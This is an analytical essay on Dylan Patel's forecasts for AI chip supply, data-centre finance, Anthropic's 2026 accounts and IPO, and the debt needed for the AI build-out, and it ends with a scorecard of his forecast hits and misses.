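Engineers do take valuable knowledge with them. In the October 2024 conversation, Patel and Jon Y described how Liang Mong Song, one of TSMC's top researchers, went to Samsung and later to SMIC, which then caught up quickly. But Patel said the engineers would still need new fabs in a place like Arizona, and it would take many years to replace what TSMC has built.

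They would also need machines. If half of the roughly 480 EUV machines that chipmakers should have in 2028 are in Taiwan, ASML would need more than two years of its entire output to replace them, even at 110 a year, with nothing left for memory makers. ASML might not be able to keep up that rate, because chipmaking tools contain many chips from Taiwan. Patel raised this problem, though he noted that lithography machines don't use especially advanced chips.

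He estimates that Intel and Samsung could supply 10 to 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year, instead of hundreds by the end of the decade. That is less than the 30 gigawatts he expects the world to add in 2026. World GDP would also shrink massively.

Losing Taiwan would stop most of the growth in AI computing, but existing data centres would keep running and every chip in use would become more valuable. Patel said that existing capacity is small compared with what companies are adding, but he forecast in August that the world will have over 200 gigawatts at the end of 2028, which is about two years of additions at the 2029 rate.

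China would then have the most complete chip industry of any country. By Patel's figures, the domestic chips it adds in 2028 would be equivalent to only 2 to 4 gigawatts of American chips, still well below what Intel and Samsung could make. By 2029 the two sides could be about equal. This assumes that China could still get foreign chips, Japanese parts and service for its ASML machines, which it probably couldn't in a war over Taiwan.

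### Chips for robots

Elon Musk has signed a large deal for Samsung to make, in Texas, the chips for his humanoid robots. Patel thinks Musk did this partly because he considers the risk to Taiwan huge. Samsung also has far fewer AI customers than TSMC. In March, the only other significant AI customer of Samsung's that Patel knew of was Nvidia, for a new chip called the LPU.

Robots need advanced chips because they run on batteries and can't spare much power. Patel therefore warned that millions of humanoids would take silicon from data centres and lower his ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year. He suggested doing most of the reasoning in the cloud, where one large model can serve many robots at once. That model would plan the task and describe the object, perhaps once a second or ten times a second, and a smaller model on the robot would control its movement.

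The chips inside the robots would hardly affect the ceiling. If each robot has one processor die of the largest possible size and each wafer yields 36 good dies, a million robots would need about 28,000 wafers. At 20 EUV passes per wafer, one EUV machine could expose them all in a year. Ten million robots a year would take fewer than ten machines, which could otherwise support about three gigawatts of AI chips.

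The cloud side could need much more. If each of ten million robots used the equivalent of one H100 full-time, they would need 14 gigawatts of data centres. The total would be much lower if many robots could share a chip.

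## Whether demand and finance will hold

Patel's physical limits matter only if customers want and can pay for every chip the industry can make. If they could afford only 60 gigawatts a year, it would make no difference that the EUV machines could support 200. Patel did not list money as a bottleneck in March, but by October he was talking about it too.

### Why demand might keep growing

In his mid-2026 interview with Sequoia, Patel said that running AI models for users will become a bigger market than oil. According to Wallstreetcn's account, he reasoned that each new model can do more useful work than the last, and that the amount of useful work grows faster than the supply of computing, so computing stays scarce.

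Patel's main evidence in March was Anthropic, which he said had added more revenue in February than in January, even though a shortage of compute was making its service unreliable. If that growth continued, he thought the return on data centres would be very high.

His own firm, SemiAnalysis, is another example. Wallstreetcn reports that it was spending less than $100,000 a year on AI in November 2025 and $11 million a year by mid-2026, or about $120,000 for each of its 90 employees. When a better model comes out, the firm's spending drops for about a week because the model needs fewer attempts at each task. Then it jumps because employees find tasks the old model couldn't do. This shows how demand can outgrow efficiency gains, but few companies are as keen on AI as SemiAnalysis.

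Patel also acknowledged that returns on data centres might be middling, that Google might be wrong to put all its spare cash into them, and that Wall Street's sceptics might be right.

Sceptics can point to how much the new capacity costs. Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026. At an annual rent of $12 billion per gigawatt, that capacity needs to bring in $360 billion a year, and the next year's additions will need more. Some of that value will show up in the advertising and cloud businesses of companies like Meta and Google, where outsiders can't easily separate it. But 李 reports that Austin Lyons, who chaired the October panel, said the AI industry's total revenue was still only a small part of what it spends.

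### What Anthropic's accounts showed

Patel made several claims about Anthropic's finances in mid-2026, before the company had published any accounts. Readers can check these claims against its IPO prospectus and later press reports.

| Patel's claim | Later figures |
|---|---|
| Annualised revenue above $50 billion | $46 billion in the second quarter, $67 billion in the third |
| Gross margin above 70% | 80%, leaving out the cost of training |
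| Profitable in April and May, and probably June | Operating income of $974 million in the second quarter |
| Positive free cash flow in the second quarter | About $3.45 billion for the first half |

The revenue rates are four times the quarterly figures in Williams's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). The margin comes from Dina's *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (2026), the operating income from EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026), and the cash flow from Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026).

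All four claims hold up, though they may have required little forecasting. Anthropic had already told investors to expect annualised revenue above $50 billion by the end of July and a second-quarter operating profit of $559 million, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026). Anthropic beat that profit target by almost 75%.

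Anthropic also reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half under standard accounting rules. Tully explains that most of this came from notes that investors can convert into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash. The loss is therefore weak evidence of whether selling AI is profitable.

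### Fifty million dollars a megawatt

Anthropic's accounts support Patel's August figure of up to $50 million of revenue per megawatt, but only for the computing that serves customers.

In the second quarter Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, so each dollar of computing brought in $2.08. At a cost of $12 million per megawatt, that is $25 million of revenue per megawatt, half of Patel's figure. But he also said labs use only about 40% of their computing to serve customers. That share of Anthropic's spending is $2.2 billion, and each dollar of it brought in about $5.20, close to his example of spending $10 to serve customers and earning $50. It also gives a gross margin of 81%, almost exactly the one Dina reports.

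The other 60% isn't optional, because a lab that stopped training new models would soon lose its customers. The company's overall profit was therefore much thinner. Anthropic's costs other than computing were about $5.0 billion in the quarter. If computing had cost 17% more, the operating profit would have disappeared.

This limits Patel's argument that the two leading labs can outbid everyone else. Anthropic can afford SpaceX's prices for some extra capacity because it can use all of that capacity to serve customers. If its whole fleet had cost twice as much, it would have lost about $4.6 billion in the quarter. To buy most of the world's computing at $25 million or more per megawatt, it would first have to earn far more from each megawatt. Patel thought revenue across a whole lab might reach $70 to 80 million per megawatt by the end of 2027, about three times the second-quarter average.

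### Slower growth

Anthropic's revenue grew by $6.9 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026 and by $5.2 billion between the second and third. Growth therefore slowed in both dollar and percentage terms, and EconoTimes reports that the company expects slower growth than in the past.

Williams suggests that revenue may keep growing exponentially after a weaker quarter, or that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, may be close to saturation. Patel gave a third explanation in August: Anthropic was using more of its new computing capacity for research, leaving less to sell.

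The evidence from the autumn is mixed. In October Anthropic was pressing its partners to finish data centres sooner because every server could be extremely profitable, according to The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*, which suggests customers were still waiting. But in November Anthropic gave back some of SpaceX's chips. They were its most expensive, so it may have replaced them with cheaper ones, but a company desperate for computing would have kept both.

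Tully counts $630 billion of computing contracts for Anthropic, which can't cancel $441 billion of them, or 70%. If Anthropic has 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2028, as Parekh reports, it will cost about $180 billion a year at ordinary rents. If other costs stay at the second quarter's 43% of revenue, Anthropic will need about $316 billion of revenue a year to break even. If its quarterly revenue keeps rising by $5.2 billion each quarter, as it did in the third, it will reach an annual rate of $254 billion by the end of 2028. Revenue growth can therefore slow a good deal in percentage terms, but it has to speed up again in dollars for Anthropic to break even, unless the other costs grow more slowly than revenue.

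Anthropic has time to correct a modest shortfall, since it had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it went public. Investors added to that, but at a lower price than it had hoped for. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, puts its market value on the first day, 19 November, at just over $1.3 trillion, below the $2 trillion people had once expected. The shares fell another 6% before trading opened the next morning. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) adds that the listing failed to revive enthusiasm for AI shares in general.

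### Projects without a customer

Demand isn't enough if the company that wants to build can't borrow. Lenders to a neocloud rely mainly on its rental income as security, because the chips lose value and few other companies could run them. They therefore ask for an offtake agreement, in which a customer with good credit promises to rent the computing capacity for years.

According to 李, Patel said in October that a year or two earlier a cloud company could usually get a loan if it offered enough interest. Now lenders turn down projects without a customer contract. Even with Anthropic or OpenAI as the customer, they may want a return of 13 to 15%. One company building for Anthropic sold bonds with a 12% interest rate for 95% of their face value. Patel put the resulting yield near 15%, which is right if the bonds run for two years. If they run for five, the yield is about 13.4%.

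CoreWeave's unsecured bonds also yielded almost 15%. Rasgon, the Bernstein analyst, pointed out that this yield reflects the price at which investors trade the bonds, and that CoreWeave pays less on its existing debt. But it would probably have to pay about 15% to borrow more without collateral.

Chips and buildings were both becoming more expensive. 李's summary of the panel puts the cost at more than $60 billion per gigawatt, up from about $40 billion in 2024. Patel's figure of $50 billion may be lower partly because it covers less, since he said in August that figures of $40 to 50 billion often leave out the building and the power plant.

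The table shows the yearly rent an owner needs to repay the whole cost with interest and buy electricity. It uses the earlier assumptions that 68% of the money goes into hardware that lasts five years and the rest into things that last 20 years.

| Interest rate | $50 billion per gigawatt | $60 billion per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $10.8 billion | $12.7 billion |
| 8% | $11.4 billion | $13.5 billion |
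| 15% | $14.0 billion | $16.5 billion |

Meta was borrowing at 5 to 6% in August, so it could roughly break even at ordinary rents. A neocloud that pays 15% and builds at the higher cost would lose money at those rents, even before paying its staff. It needs a customer who will keep paying well above $13 billion for years.

This hurts startups and small companies most. A startup may be willing to pay more per hour than Microsoft, but it can't credibly promise to rent chips for five years, so nobody can borrow to build for it. Patel said companies other than the hyperscalers build nearly half of all new capacity. If those companies can't get loans, fewer chips will sell, even while users complain of a shortage.

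In some projects, Nvidia has begun agreeing to rent the cluster itself, at a price that leaves the cloud company almost no profit, so the lender knows that somebody will pay. If the cloud company finds a customer at a higher price, Nvidia takes a share of the difference. Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs, similarly lets Anthropic pay for chips in instalments.

These arrangements make more projects possible, but they concentrate the risk. In a slump, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and also have to rent clusters that nobody else wanted.

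### Eleven trillion dollars

The hyperscalers used to pay for their data centres out of profits. By August, Patel said, most of them were spending all their spare cash and borrowing more. Microsoft was the exception. Stratechery's *Nvidia’s Risky Business* reports that it still had $19.6 billion of free cash flow in one quarter and wasn't borrowing to fund its capex.

Patel's firm expects the AI build-out to cost about $11 trillion between 2024 and 2029, of which companies would pay $6 trillion in cash and borrow $5 trillion. Hyperscalers issued $108 billion of debt in 2025 and $194 billion in part of 2026, according to Goldman Sachs' *How AI debt is reshaping the credit market* (2026). Even allowing for loans to their suppliers and to neoclouds, borrowing would have to grow several times over to reach $5 trillion by 2029.

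Patel guessed that Meta would happily pay 8% to borrow, because it expects a high return on computing. He and the host worried that other borrowers, including banks, food companies and governments, would then have to offer more too, and that shares in steady businesses would fall. A company that earns $1 a year forever is worth $20 to an investor who wants a 5% return but only $12.50 to one who wants 8%.

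The host's main concern was government debt. He said the United States already spends about 20% of its tax revenue on interest. By his calculation, a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would bring that to 25% within five years, and a rise of five points would bring it above 40%, even without new borrowing. He thinks the United States could cope if it taxed data centres, but countries such as Pakistan and Nigeria might default. About 40 countries defaulted in the 1980s, after the Federal Reserve raised rates sharply.

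Interest rates did rise in 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, the speakers note that the yield on 30-year US government bonds had reached 5.31%, the highest since 2007, and name AI borrowing as one of several causes. It can't yet be the largest, since the US government borrows $2 trillion a year by the host's figure, ten times what Goldman Sachs counts for the hyperscalers in 2026. If AI companies borrow the full $5 trillion by 2029, they will need over $1 trillion a year, which would make the effect the two men describe much more likely.

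Patel's forecasts of money and of gigawatts aren't quite consistent. He expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027, about 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. At $50 billion each, those 240 to 250 gigawatts would cost at least $12 trillion, more than the $11 trillion he forecasts for a period that also includes 2024 and 2025. At $60 billion each, they would cost over $14 trillion. Building 200 gigawatts a year, the most he thinks lithography will allow, would cost $10 trillion a year at the lower price, which the host put at nearly a tenth of the world economy. Unless computing gets much cheaper or AI revenue grows enormously, a lack of money will limit the industry before a shortage of EUV machines does.

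Rasgon saw an advantage in a shortage of finance. If it slows the AI build-out, supply may stay closer to demand and the eventual crash may be smaller. During the dot-com boom, telecom companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and some of it is still unused. He expected the industry to manage for at least another year or two, provided that revenue kept growing.

### Why nobody pays for more mirrors

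The host doubted that a bottleneck so profitable to relieve would persist under capitalism. He estimated that $6 billion of factory investment lets the industry make another gigawatt of chips every year. If each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year, the chips made over five years would earn $1.5 trillion in that time (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 gigawatt-years).

This leaves out most of the investment, because five gigawatts of data centres cost another $250 billion. At Anthropic's second-quarter average of $25 billion per gigawatt, revenue would be $375 billion. The return drops from $250 to about $1.50 per dollar invested, and the lab still has to pay its staff and other costs from that.

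Patel agreed that $10 billion for Zeiss would help raise mirror output, but he thought the world was too short of capital for anyone to offer it before 2029. That reason is weak, because $10 billion is about 1% of what the industry spends in a year. His other explanation, that suppliers take a long time to believe in the demand, is more convincing.

### Who pays for the forecasts

SemiAnalysis gets about 60% of its revenue from the industry, including AI labs, chipmakers and cloud companies, and about 40% from hedge funds. This gives Patel very good access. His staff include former employees of ASML, TSMC, Nvidia and OpenAI, and they track land purchases, permits and turbine orders to estimate what companies are building.

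It also gives him reasons to make the subject sound urgent. Predictions of scarcity attract subscribers, and many of his clients own shares that rise when people believe the predictions. Companies whose chips and clouds he rates have given his firm more than $50 million of hardware for its benchmarks. The podcast host who interviewed him in mid-2026 introduced him as a new partner and said that SemiAnalysis had been working with the fund company WisdomTree for months. In August, Patel cited Jane Street, which sponsors Dwarkesh's podcast, as one example of a customer that profits from AI.

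On the other hand, Patel's clients include both buyers and sellers of chips, and they would lose money if his numbers were consistently too high or too low. They can also compare his numbers with their own orders, which the public can't do. When the host asked how many gigawatts Google would have at the end of 2027, Patel answered, "Buy my data." He was also deliberately vague about which labs had paid $2.40 an hour for H100s. Readers have to take such figures on trust until a company publishes accounts, as Anthropic did.

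### Why markets were slow to price memory

The host asked why SemiAnalysis's hedge-fund clients hadn't all made a fortune if the firm saw the memory shortage coming. The client he had in mind was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a fund that bets on AI.

Patel said that others had made money too, but that Aschenbrenner was the only client who ever told him his numbers were too low. The technical argument, that reasoning models need far more memory, was simple. But to act on it, an investor also had to know how few memory factories were under construction and believe that AI use would grow enormously, and few people combined all three. Patel said that a year before the interview, anyone who predicted that memory prices would quadruple sounded crazy.

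The host objected that the bet had paid off within a year and didn't depend on a distant singularity. Patel replied that nobody buys memory shares on this theory without first believing in the AI boom. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the other investors were foolish, since a pause in AI progress could have brought back the memory makers' losses of 2023. Investors remained wary even after the shortage arrived. In August Patel mentioned memory companies trading at only two or three times annual earnings.

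### Hits and misses

Patel's public forecasts can be scored only roughly, because he doesn't publish a full list and sells the most detailed ones.

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Memory will be AI's biggest loser (an early article) | Wrong |
| Reasoning models will greatly increase memory demand (December 2024) | Right |
| Four hyperscalers will spend $600 billion in 2026 | Too low; their October guidance was $720 to 740 billion |
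| AI labs' margins will rise a lot in 2026 (March) | Right for Anthropic |
| Phone sales may fall to 800 million in 2026 (March) | Far too low; IDC expects 1.09 billion |
| ASML will make 80 EUV tools in 2027 and little more than 100 in 2030 (March) | Probably too low; ASML plans about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028 |

The two memory forecasts contradict each other. Patel wrote the first when AI servers used much less memory than ordinary ones, and he changed his mind within months of OpenAI releasing o1, about a year before memory prices rose. He quickly saw what a new kind of model meant for suppliers, but he hadn't foreseen the model itself. Another change in how models work could reduce the need for memory or computing just as suddenly.

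In each of his numerical misses, Patel underestimated how strongly people would respond to a shortage. Hyperscalers spent more than he expected, phone buyers accepted higher prices, and ASML found ways to build more machines.
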